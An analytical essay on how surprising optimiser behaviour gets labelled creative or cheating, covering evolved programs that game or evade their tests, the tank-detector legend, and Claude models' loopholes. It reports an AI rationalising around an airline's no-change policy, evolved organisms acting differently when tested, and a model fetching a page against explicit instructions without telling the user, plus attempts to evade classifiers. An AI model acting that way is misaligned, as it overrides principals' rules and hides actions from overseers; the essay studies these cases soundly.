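Testing every case only helps if the test checks for the right result. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, once had to fix a sorting program whose tests checked that the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list is never out of order, so this repair would pass on every possible input. In another GenProg experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores.

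Two researchers in the collection undervalued their own results until colleagues corrected them. Carole Knibbe, whose doctoral project on a model called Aevol was going badly, mentioned in a corridor that genome size, both coding and non-coding, seemed to scale with mutation rate. She added that this was surely trivial. The bioinformatician Laurent Duret told her that the non-coding part was "a scoop", since no model had predicted it. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, noticed that some digital organisms kept cooperative genes that reduced their own fitness, because those genes overlapped with essential ones. He took this for an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature. In both cases, colleagues who knew more biology gave the same data a more favourable label.

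### Cheats that count as creative

Lehman and colleagues use the word "creative" for cheats as well as legitimate solutions, so their collection doesn't fit the idea that people simply call welcome results creative and unwelcome ones cheats. They put the GenProg stories under the heading "Creative Program Repair" and refer to evolution's "creative mischief". In the introduction to the misspecified fitness functions, they use a comparison with lawyers who find subtle loopholes to explain why an exploit can be creative. They also use the language of cheating for a legitimate solution, writing that Hodjat's system "exploited" the order of the rules while listing its solution as valid.

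This is what one would expect from people who adopted the standard definition of creativity. It also suits a paper arguing that evolution is creative, so it may not reflect how other people talk. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the two labels exclude each other. The collection uses the word "legitimate" to separate its stories.

Some decisions about which solutions are legitimate seem hard to justify by mechanism alone. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the overlap. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the creatures vibrate across the floor. Lehman and colleagues list this as unintended debugging, and Cheney's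 team patched the simulator.

Avida, a platform in which small self-copying programs evolve, produced a similar fault. Each program copies its instructions in a loop and checks whether it has reached the end. When a program had an odd number of instructions and a mutation added a second copying instruction to the loop, the program checked only after every two copies and missed the end. It then copied itself again, so its offspring had a genome twice as long.

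Both behaviours arose because a check ran too rarely. Lehman and colleagues call the Avida mechanism unintended, but they class the doubled genomes as convergence with biology because living things sometimes duplicate their whole genomes too. The Avida researchers were studying how genomes evolve, so an accident that lengthened genomes interested them, while Cheney's team wanted movement that made physical sense.

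Whether deception counts as cheating also depends on the research question. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small wheeled robots that earned fitness by finding food and avoiding poison, and that could signal with blue lights. After some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison. In other experiments, robots lit up at the food, then hid the light by driving behind it. The collection presents these behaviours as valid solutions because the study was about how communication evolves.

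An anecdote about Charles Ofria's digital organisms appears under misspecified fitness functions. To study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, he needed to stop them from replicating faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so they passed the test and replicated quickly elsewhere.

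Some systems have no set goal that a behaviour could violate. Tom Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, has no fitness function, and programs compete only to persist. Some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying code. Others took processor time from cooperating organisms, and Lehman and colleagues call these "cheaters", a term from biology that implies no wrongdoing. Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but parasites evolved the first time it ran without crashing.

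### The warning about hindsight

Before telling any of these stories, Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, which makes it part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Most of the anecdotes come with an explanation, and readers who discount the surprise after reading it are discounting the paper's main evidence. Lehman and colleagues add that experimenters are generally in a good position to report their own surprise.

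They had reason to worry. Within weeks, Improbable Research, the humour outlet behind the Ig Nobel Prizes, posted an item about the collection headlined *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018). A "duh moment" is a mistake anyone should have seen coming.

In some of the stories, it can seem that the researchers should have prevented the problem from the beginning. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. The networks scored well with almost no connections, ignoring most of what they could sense, because the experiment always alternated food and poison and a network only had to reverse its last result. The researchers easily fixed this by randomizing the order.

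The best answer to the "duh" reading, that these problems were obvious, is that experimenters often failed again after the first surprise, when they knew what kind of trouble to expect. Krcah replaced his faulty measure of jumping with another faulty one. The physicists working with William Punch patched their energy model so that carbon atoms could no longer share one point in space, but the next search returned low-energy results that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Ofria changed his test environment so that its inputs matched the normal ones. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that did so half the time had an even chance of getting through the test, and could speed up afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

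That argument supports the experimenters' foresight better than it supports exactly how surprised they say they were. Some were recalling events from two decades earlier and already knew the explanation, so hindsight could have made them remember less surprise than they felt. Wanting to tell a good story would have the opposite effect. Lehman and colleagues accept that their evidence is self-reported. They suggest that others survey how often researchers are surprised, or even measure physiological signals while they work, which they admit would be expensive.

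### Why the surprises went unpublished

Researchers had mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth, in laboratories and as comic relief in talks. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Many scientists regard surprise as too subjective for a scientific paper. The surprising behaviour was often irrelevant to the research question or got in the way of answering it. Papers also conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often enforce this.

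The second reason matters most for the labels because it affects some kinds of surprise more than others. An exploit usually gets in the way, so researchers fix the bug and move on, whereas a surprise that answers the research question can become the paper. The published record therefore tends to leave out cheats more often than legitimate solutions. The collection corrects for this by gathering what the papers left out, although a call for surprising stories introduces another selection bias.

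Because papers conventionally report successful experiments, they tend to leave out the repairs as well as the surprises. Readers see the fitness function that worked but not the earlier versions. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise newcomers to read papers critically and to lower their expectations when they try a published technique on a new problem. Reviewers sometimes draw out oddities instead of suppressing them, though. Avida's doubled genomes were discovered because reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction asked about data that fell into two separate groups.

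## The tank detector: a story retold without a source

Unlike most of the digital evolution anecdotes, perhaps the best-known story about a program that learned the wrong thing has no account from anyone who took part.

In the version that Fraser (1998) tells in *Neural Network Follies*, the Pentagon of the 1980s wants a computer that can spot hidden tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone. They lock half of each set in a vault and train a neural network on the rest until it gets every answer right. It then classifies the photographs from the vault correctly too. The Pentagon commissions a fresh set to make sure, and this time the answers are random. Eventually somebody notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the ones without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell them apart by the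 colour of the sky.

The optimizer here is the training procedure, and the specification is the set of labelled photographs. Holding back some photographs is a sound precaution against overfitting, which means memorizing the training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. A network that had only memorized would have to guess at the held-back photographs, and the chance of guessing 100 in a row correctly is $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. But the held-back photographs were taken on the same days as the training photographs, so a network could use the sky to classify both sets correctly. This is dataset bias, and only photographs from another source can reveal it.

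### The search for an origin

The independent writer Gwern Branwen, like several others, looked for a primary source for more than five years without finding one. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* he collects about two dozen versions of the story. The oldest in print, from 1992, is by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, and his brother Stuart. A similar story appeared in a BBC documentary series in November 1991.

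The versions differ in almost every detail. The Dreyfus brothers put the tanks in the sunny pictures, while Fraser puts them in the cloudy ones. Tomaso Poggio of MIT told the New York Times in 2017 that the program had to separate American tanks from Russian ones, and that the American tanks stood in the sun. In a programming tutorial from 2000, the sun shines on the Soviet tanks. In Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI, a photographer photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the clue is the angle of the shadows. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. A lecture from 2002 sets the story in the Gulf War, with robot tanks that open fire on hazy days. One man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

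The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In 2013 he wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had used the story, to say that it came from him. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end he said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the picture without them from a cloudy one. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not claim that anybody ever checked.

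Branwen connects the talk with a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a layered network in 1962–63 to recognize tanks in aerial photographs and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, after which the money promised to his team went to a rival optical method. Branwen supposes that people who heard Fredkin's suggestion passed it on until it became a finding, and that the team, with its results classified and its funding gone, never published a rebuttal. Later tellers then had to invent how the Army found out. Fredkin's email and Kanal's memoir support the beginning and end of this account, but the steps between are guesswork.

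Branwen also argues that the early research could not have made the error in the story. A 1962 report on the project discusses a Laplacian, an operation that replaces the brightness $f(x,y)$ of each point in an image with a comparison to its neighbours. In its simplest form it is

$$L(x,y) = f(x{+}1,y) + f(x{-}1,y) + f(x,y{+}1) + f(x,y{-}1) - 4f(x,y)$$

If a sunny day adds the same amount $c$ to every point, $L$ changes by $4c - 4c = 0$, so the extra brightness does not affect a detector that works from $L$. The team also reduced its images to pure black and white. The photographs seem to have been taken from too low an altitude to include clouds, and in similar lighting.

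This makes the error in the story unlikely, but "could not" is too strong. Sunshine also raises contrast, and doubling every brightness value doubles $L$, so a fixed cut-off between black and white might still mark more edges on a sunny day. Branwen is more cautious in his detailed discussion than in his introduction, and says only that it is unclear whether the method could have responded to overall brightness. It is also uncertain whether this was the project Fredkin heard about, because Kanal's team calculated the network's settings statistically and did not train a random net.

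The blogger Jeff Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, gives other reasons to doubt the story. Even early tellers called it a legend, nobody involved has come forward, and it lets the listener feel superior to the experts of the day. Kaufman had assumed that such work began much later than it did, and he corrected his dates after a reader pointed him to Kanal and Randall's paper. Another reader commented that his own doctoral supervisor seemed to know of the events more directly, but gave no place or date.

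Branwen expects that a real failure would have left some trace, such as a report that the Army has since declassified. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because secrecy would hide failed projects as well as successful ones.

### What the tellers call it

All the tellers agree that the detector failed, but they describe what it did differently. Most treat it as a blunder. A chemistry tutorial from 1994 blames the photographs, citing the rule "garbage in—garbage out". The philosopher Dennis Polis concludes from the story that training a neural net is mindless, since the system had no idea what anyone wanted. A blog post, *What exactly do Artificial Neural Networks learn?* (2014), warns that nobody can tell whether a net is "cheating".

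Others give the network some credit. The Dreyfus brothers call the result "creative but unintelligent generalization", and add that one could equally say the net had been using a different definition of the category all along. They wanted to show that a network must have a lot in common with a human brain before it will generalize as people do, and that argument works only if the net's choice was reasonable as well as wrong.

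Minsky went further, although he had co-written a book on the limits of perceptrons, the early neural networks in his version of the story. In a 2011 recording he says that the researchers were embarrassed, but that it was "very clever of the perceptron" to find a way to tell the pictures apart. He judges the system and its designers separately, which few tellers do.

Minsky names no institution or person for the tank story, but in the same recording he tells a similar story that is better sourced. A friend of his in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one set usually ended with whole notes in a bottom corner of the page and the other with quarter notes. He told his friend, who checked the data and confirmed that the machine was using this difference.

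In Whitby's version, the researchers disagree when the network answers "tank" for a picture in which a sand dune completely hides the tank. The young ones expect a Nobel Prize, and the old ones think something has gone wrong. Whitby says the old ones are usually right, as they were here. Both groups react before anyone knows the cause, much as Babak Hodjat's team distrusted a solution with too few rules until a full test proved it correct. Whitby calls the shadows an "extremely effective" way of sorting the training pictures, but certainly not a way of recognizing tanks.

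The network fails in every version of the story, so the result can't explain why the names differ. They differ because the tellers have different tasks in mind. The network sorted the given photographs perfectly, but it was no use for finding tanks. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) makes this dependence on the task explicit for shortcut learning in general, which means relying on a clue that happens to work in the training data. It calls such learning "ecologically rational" for the original data and compares it to studying only to pass the test, which may be perfectly sensible for students who want a good grade.

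### The husky and the wolf

A newer story is already changing in the same way, but its original source is available. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) wanted to test LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by showing which parts of the input influenced it most. They needed a classifier with a known flaw, and they write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an existing Google image network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

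They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky on snow, which it called a wolf. The students answered the same questions before and after they saw LIME's explanations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
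| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. There was also no comparison group that answered twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Still, the experiment gives a figure for how often trained people overlook this kind of flaw, while the tank story offers only an anecdote. More than a third trusted the classifier even though both of its mistakes involved snow.

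Retellings leave out that the test was deliberate. In 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk cited the paper but wrote of a network that "learned incorrectly", and added that the dogs stood on grass. In December 2021, five years after the test, a commenter on the technology site Slashdot (2021) told the tank story as fact, then described a network that was meant to identify dog breeds but had learned that snow meant a husky. The comment presented the test as an accident and swapped the animals, since snow meant a wolf in the original.

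Ribeiro and colleagues intended the classifier to rely on snow, and it did, so it does not meet the definition of specification gaming. A retelling that omits their intention makes it sound like a perfect example.

### Whether to keep telling it

Many people who doubt the tank story tell it anyway. Fraser writes that it might be apocryphal but that this doesn't matter, because it perfectly illustrates the biggest problem with neural networks. Henderson and Rothe (2017) make the same defence in *Picasso*, which presents a tool that shows which parts of an image affect a network's answer. Unlike the network in the story, theirs used features of the tank itself, and it became much less sure that it was looking at a tank when they covered the treads.

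Branwen objects that the story gives a wrong idea of how common and how serious the problem is. He argues that it is less likely now because engineers usually start from a network already trained on over a million varied images, and they randomly brighten and darken the training pictures, so overall brightness is a poor clue. He cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier trained on one image collection fell from 57% to 36% on another, a real loss but far from total failure. If dataset bias often made deployed systems useless, he adds, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need a fiction from 50 years ago.

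Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, discussed Branwen's argument in October 2017, and several thought that something like the story had happened or easily could. One had built a small self-driving car that turned out to steer by the lights overhead instead of the lanes. Another pointed to a network for identifying individual whales, which had relied on the waves. Somebody replied that the whale network had scored barely better than chance, whereas the tank network in the story seemed to work. The discussion also included a technical objection to Branwen's claim that standard image preparation removes differences in brightness. Most popular image networks subtract an average taken over the whole collection, which leaves a dark photograph darker than a bright one.

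One commenter called the speculation silly and said people should build such a dataset and see. Patrick Leask, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI later did so. "We made that story real", they write in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They quoted Fraser's version, in which the tanks are under cloud, but built the opposite, with images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. They then fine-tuned a modern pretrained image model on these images and reproduced the faulty detector. This weakens Branwen's case that pretraining protects a network, but a dataset biased on purpose cannot show how often the problem arises by accident.

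Accidental cases exist, and one in Branwen's own collection closely resembles the legend. Thomas Dietterich's group was training a classifier to recognize 54 classes of insects, which student workers photographed in alcohol one class at a time. The alcohol contained bubbles that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an analysis showed that it relied on the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich wrote that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book", even if the original story was apocryphal.

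Later evidence also suggests that the problem is not rare. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) argue that models can still find shortcuts in a dataset made many times larger. Michael Lones (2024), in The Gradient's *Why Doesn’t My Model Work?*, suggests that many datasets, perhaps most, contain misleading correlations. He describes models that seemed to detect Covid in chest scans but had learned to detect posture, because the sick were more often lying down. He introduces the tank story with "allegedly" and then blames the weather and the time of day in a single sentence.

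Branwen's argument about seriousness is stronger. He says that dataset bias tends to show up as soon as somebody uses the system on something new, and that better data can fix it, whereas no amount of data will correct a faulty reward. He also fears that an amusing story about a network fooled by clouds makes AI look like a toy whose failures are easy to spot. A documented military case supports him only in part. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, an experimental program trained to find a single missile launcher from an oblique angle was right about 25% of the time when it had to find several from almost directly above. A test exposed the problem, as Branwen would expect, but the program's reported confidence was 90%, so its output gave no warning.

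Several commenters favoured presenting the story as a parable and saying so, but the warning tends to get lost. Hubert Dreyfus called it a "legend" in the 1992 article with his brother, but left the word out of an almost identical passage in a book published the same year. One Hacker News commenter had heard it as an undergraduate from a professor who believed it. The AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 29*, describing it as potentially apocryphal but also naming the United States government as both the alleged developer and the party harmed. Dietterich's insect example illustrates the same lesson, is just as easy to remember, and has a named witness.

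Branwen offers a long list of real cases of misspecified rewards to tell instead of the tank story, and he accepts some of them on the word of someone who was there. For the Lego brick case on that list, he quotes the sentence by Popov and colleagues in which the agent "flips the brick", but he summarises it just above as the arm knocking the blocks over.

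## Claude Opus 4.5 and the airline ticket: one workaround, two descriptions

Many people who disagreed about the tank detector knew different versions of the story. In November 2025, by contrast, the AI company Anthropic described a single behaviour in two ways on the same day.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a large language model from Anthropic, a program that learns from huge amounts of text, can hold a conversation and, when connected to other software, can take actions such as changing a booking. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, is a short announcement aimed mainly at customers. The *System Card* (2025) is a report of about 150 pages on the model's abilities and safety. Both describe a test in which the model found a way to change an airline ticket that seemed unchangeable under the airline's policy.

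### The test and the workaround

The test comes from Sierra's benchmark τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench"). The model plays a customer service agent for a shop, an airline or a telecoms company, and a second model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records but must follow the company's written policy. The airline's policy prohibits changes to flights in basic economy, its most restricted class. In one scenario, a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy booking, and the correct response under the benchmark is to refuse.

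Anthropic printed part of the reasoning that Opus 4.5 wrote out before answering. It goes as follows:

1. The customer wants to fly two days later. The model notes that the policy clearly rules out modifying a basic economy flight.
2. It checks the rule on cabins and finds that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights".
3. It plans to upgrade the customer to economy or business class, for which the customer would have to pay more.
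4. The booking would then no longer be in basic economy, so the ban would no longer apply, and the model could move the flights by two days.

In the system card, Anthropic adds an optional last step of downgrading the customer again. The policy permits each step on its own, but together they give the customer the change that the policy was supposed to prevent.

The system card also describes a second loophole: in some conversations, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification" under the policy. This depends more on wording than the upgrade does. A customer who upgrades has paid for a ticket that allows changes, whereas cancelling and rebooking moves the flight and stays within the rule only because the agent calls it something else.

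### Two documents, one company

The benchmark marked the workaround as a failure. Anthropic's two documents treat it like this:

| | Launch post | System card |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | An "insightful (and legitimate) way" to solve the problem | "Discovering and exploiting technical loopholes" to help users |
| Routes described | Upgrade, then change | Upgrade, then change, then perhaps downgrade; or cancel and rebook |
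| Why it failed the test | Nobody had anticipated this way of helping | The grading expected an outright refusal |
| Main lesson | The model feels like "a meaningful step forward" | Companies should write more precise policies |

The model may have been marked as failing because the test's makers hadn't thought of upgrading first, in which case the benchmark was too narrow and the model deserved the point. Or they may have wanted the customer not to get the change, in which case finding a new way to get it was still a failure. The system card supports the second explanation, since Anthropic describes the outcome there as one "the policy was designed to prevent".

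The word "legitimate" needs some caution too. In its printed reasoning, Opus 4.5 calls the plan "a legitimate path within the policy". In the launch post, Anthropic adopts this judgement from the model it was testing, and supports it only with the policy wording that the model had already found.

After praising the model's "creative problem solving" in the launch post, Anthropic warns: "In other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking". It adds that preventing this kind of misalignment is one aim of its safety testing, but it doesn't explain how the airline case differs. Anyone who accepts the system card's account of the policy's purpose would have to call the upgrade a clever path around an intended constraint.

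Anthropic also calls the sequences "creative" in the system card, and says they show sophisticated reasoning and close reading. The system card describes the results as "nuanced" in terms of alignment, or how well the model's behaviour fits what people want from it. The model was helpful and went out of its way to find a solution within the rules, but it followed the letter of its instructions and not their spirit. The two documents agree on most of the facts but emphasise different ones. A customer who read only the launch post would not learn about cancelling and rebooking, or about the downgrade at the end.

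Some readers noticed the difference at once. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a post on an engineer's blog, quotes the praise from the launch post, says marketing materials "only scratch the surface", and covers the same behaviour under the heading "Exploiting loopholes". The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* uses the heading "When creative reasoning looks like rule-bending" and reports that Anthropic acknowledged the behaviour could be viewed as reward hacking. This differs slightly from the launch post, where Anthropic said so only of similar behaviour in other contexts.

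### Is it specification gaming?

The terms are harder to apply to the airline test than to the Lego brick because the test has two specifications: the airline's policy, which the model can read, and the benchmark's grading, which it can't. Opus 4.5 satisfied the letter of the policy without achieving its purpose, which fits the definition of specification gaming. However, it lost points by doing so, whereas the Lego arm and the CoastRunners boat earned high scores by routes their designers didn't want. The airline agent also gave a customer what he wanted, so its behaviour was close to the reverse of reward hacking, if that term means chasing a score at the expense of the task.

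Opus 4.5 also had much more information than the Lego arm, which received none about its designers' aim. It had a written policy in ordinary English and whatever it had learned from its training text about airlines and cheap tickets, so it could at least have guessed why an airline would forbid changes to its most restricted fare. It is therefore more reasonable to complain that Opus 4.5 went against the spirit of the rule than to say the same of the arm, although the model may simply have read the rule on changing cabins as permission.

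### Motive and wording

Anthropic writes in the system card that the behaviour "appeared to be driven by empathy for users in difficult circumstances". The company bases this on the model's reasoning. For example, when one simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking".

Expressions of sympathy and the search for a loophole occurred in the same conversations, which is fairly weak evidence that the sympathy caused the search. A better test would be to give the model the same request from a customer who was merely inconvenienced and check whether it looked for a workaround as often. Anthropic reports no such comparison. The reasoning Anthropic printed in the launch post contains no sympathy and reads more like someone working through a list of options. The model may also have learned to look hard for solutions whoever is asking.

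The evidence about wording is better because Anthropic tested a change to it. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to make clear that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, direct or indirect, the model stopped exploiting the loopholes. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the behaviour occurred before or after, but the result suggests that the model would respect the airline's purpose once it was stated, whatever had made it look for a workaround.

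Anthropic therefore advises companies to write policies precisely enough to close loopholes, particularly when they want to prevent an outcome and not just a method. This doesn't require foreseeing every trick, which the researchers in the collection by Lehman and colleagues often failed to do even after a first surprise. The new wording stated the policy's purpose instead of banning the upgrade and the cancellation separately, so it also covers routes nobody has thought of yet. The Lego researchers couldn't do the same, because a reward function can't include a purpose stated in words.

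The repair also puts the responsibility on whoever wrote the policy. That is convenient for the company selling the model, but not necessarily wrong. Krakovna and colleagues, who had no product to sell, also blamed the specification for the Lego flip.

### What happened to the scores

The mark matters to Anthropic because people use benchmarks like this one to compare models. Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline section, which fixes several problems with the tasks and the grading, including the handling of the loopholes, and submitted the fixes to the benchmark's makers. Anthropic reports these scores:

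| Model | Original airline section | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

A footnote elsewhere in the card gives 67.9% as the original score for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was level with Sonnet 4.5 or slightly behind it on the original section, but led by about ten points on the corrected version.

Much of the gain may come from the other fixes rather than the loopholes, because Opus 4.1 gained 14.9 points, nearly as much as Opus 4.5's 17.7, and Anthropic describes the loophole behaviour only for Opus 4.5. It is unclear from the published description whether the corrected version accepts the upgrade as a valid answer or rewrites the policy to prevent it. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. It includes the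 retail and telecoms sections in its main results table and mentions the airline section only in the footnote.

### The customer, the airline and the test

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whom the model's behaviour is supposed to be aligned to. He concludes that it was aligned, provided nobody had told the model to obey the spirit of the rules or to maximize short-term profits. He calls it "munchkining rather than reward hacking", munchkin being role-playing slang for a player who takes every advantage the rules allow. He would expect a human agent who spotted the option to do the same, or at least to agree if the customer brought it up, and he says human agents have done it for him. He thinks an airline that objects should fix the rule.

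Mowshowitz makes an exception for explicit instructions. If the company tells the model to follow the spirit of the rules, or not to suggest ways round them, he thinks it should comply. This fits Anthropic's finding about the rewritten policy, because the model did what he thinks it should do in both cases.

The argument for the airline starts from the fact that the agent works for it. An airline can sell some seats cheaply because passengers give up the right to change their plans, and it would not want an employee to tell them how to get that right back. Mowshowitz put the question to several models. Opus 4.5 called it a hard decision and leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline, in increasing order of confidence. He doesn't say how he worded the question, so this shows only that models from different companies can disagree about the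 case.

Whether the airline loses anything depends on how many people know the trick. Suppose an economy ticket costs $d$ more than basic economy, and a passenger has a probability $p$ of needing to change the flight. Buying a changeable ticket in advance costs the extra $d$ every time. A passenger who knows that an upgrade will be available later can buy the cheap ticket and pay only when plans change, so the average extra cost is

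$$p \times d$$

If the fare difference is $60 and passengers have a one in ten chance of changing their flight, the airline collects an average of $6 per passenger instead of $60. These numbers are invented, and a real airline might charge more for a late upgrade. But they show why an airline could welcome one grieving passenger who pays to upgrade and still object to an agent that suggests it to everyone. Downgrading afterwards is even worse for the airline. If it refunds the difference, the passenger has changed a basic economy ticket at no extra cost, and the ban on changes has no effect.

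However, the policy itself lets basic economy passengers change cabin. A passenger could ask for an upgrade on Monday and a flight change on Tuesday, and an agent who followed the rules would have to agree to both. Opus 4.5's contribution was to tell the customer that this was possible. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an employee should volunteer information that helps the customer at the employer's expense, and people disagree about that for human employees too.

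Nobody was harmed in the test, since the airline, the customer and the death in the family were all fictional. It's hard to say what a fictional airline intended, and the nearest thing to its intention is the view of the people who wrote the tasks. They expected a refusal, so by their standard the model failed. Whether a real airline would approve depends on the airline, and some might be happy to sell the upgrade.

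### The drawing that Opus 5 could not view

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gave several examples of the later model's "agency and thoroughness". In one, the model had to write code to rebuild a machine part in FreeCAD, a 3D design program, from a drawing. The setup "intentionally" gave it no way to view the drawing directly. Opus 5 wrote its own computer vision program, extracted the geometry from the raw pixels and reconstructed the part.

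A model that accepts images normally receives a picture in a form it can process directly. If it doesn't, it can still open the file as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each point. A program can search the grid for lines and circles and measure the distances between them, and the model can then read the measurements as text.

The task comes from Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 difficult tasks that its makers now call Terminal-Bench 3.0. Harbor, which hosts the task list, has two entries with FreeCAD in their names, one for a spring clip and one for a platform drawing. Anthropic doesn't say which one it means, though the platform drawing seems more likely.

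Anthropic says that Opus 5 succeeded repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup solved the task after five attempts. Five failures don't show that a model can't solve the task, since a model that solves it 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in six ($0.7^5$). The competing models may also have failed at some other part of the job, such as building the 3D model.

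Whether Opus 5 evaded a barrier or overcame a difficulty depends on why the setup had no viewer. Anthropic uses the word "intentionally" in its launch post, so somebody chose this, but it doesn't say who or why. Opus 5 had to rebuild the part shown in the drawing, so the information in the drawing can hardly have been off limits. Leaving out the viewer would make sense as a way to make the task harder, or to test whether a model can work without one.

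"Difficulty overcome" is the better description on this evidence, because Anthropic counts the reconstructions as successes and mentions no instruction against reading the pixels. The airline had a written rule meant to prevent an outcome, and there is no sign of such a rule here. The description might not fit a test of whether a model invents a part when the right response is to admit that the drawing is unreadable.

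Retellings have already moved the story towards the other description. The entrepreneur Greg Isenberg called it his favourite detail of the launch and wrote that Anthropic had "blocked" the model from viewing the image. An automatic Chinese summary attached to a copy of his post said the model lacked "permission" to view images. Both retellings were admiring, but they described a missing tool as a restriction, and the same wording could easily make the episode look like a security breach.

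### How the Opus 5 system card treats similar behaviour

The Frontier-Bench section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives scores and the setup but does not discuss the drawing. The model earned an average of 44.4% of the available reward over five attempts at each task. Other sections give a fair idea of how Anthropic would classify the case.

In its section on images, Anthropic treats analysing pictures with code as an ordinary skill. One of its benchmarks there, BenchCAD, is similar to the drawing task, since the model sees pictures of a part from several angles and writes code to build it. The score is the overlap between the volume of the model's part, $A$, and the volume of the real one, $B$:

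$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A perfect copy scores 1. Opus 5 scored 0.366 without tools and 0.821 when it could crop the images, analyse them with code and check its work. The model could also view the pictures, but nobody would call measuring them a workaround.

In its section on behaviour during training, Anthropic defines reward hacking as exploiting loopholes "that go against the spirit of a task". It lists unwanted behaviours it saw in some cases, including getting round a restriction to reach a tool or information the model was not supposed to have. The drawing does not fit this well, because the model was supposed to use it. Another listed behaviour, "rationalizing around an explicit constraint on narrow semantic grounds", fits the earlier model's argument that cancelling and rebooking a flight is not a modification well.

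The unwelcome case most similar to the drawing involves a web page. A near-final version of Opus 5 could not open the page with the tool it had for this purpose, so it fetched the page with a command-line program called curl. As with the drawing, the model could not get at some content in the normal way and used code instead. But here its instructions clearly told it not to fetch pages that way. It considered the rule, reasoned that a strict reading would be absurd, fetched the page anyway, and did not tell the user. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and these included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest". Such translations are uncertain evidence of what a model represents, but the broken instruction and the failure to tell the user are clear without them.

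The two cases are roughly matched, and their different labels have a sound basis. Anthropic praised one workaround and reported the other as circumvention. Both worked, so success can't explain the difference, but an explicit prohibition can. Anthropic says it saw the model try to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

The model also turned down some loopholes, and this can attract suspicion too. Anthropic checked 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. An automatic grader flagged 18 of them as at least slightly concerning or strange. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to get more points but decided not to use it, because it thought this would be "gaming" the test or a "hack", or would miss the point of the task.

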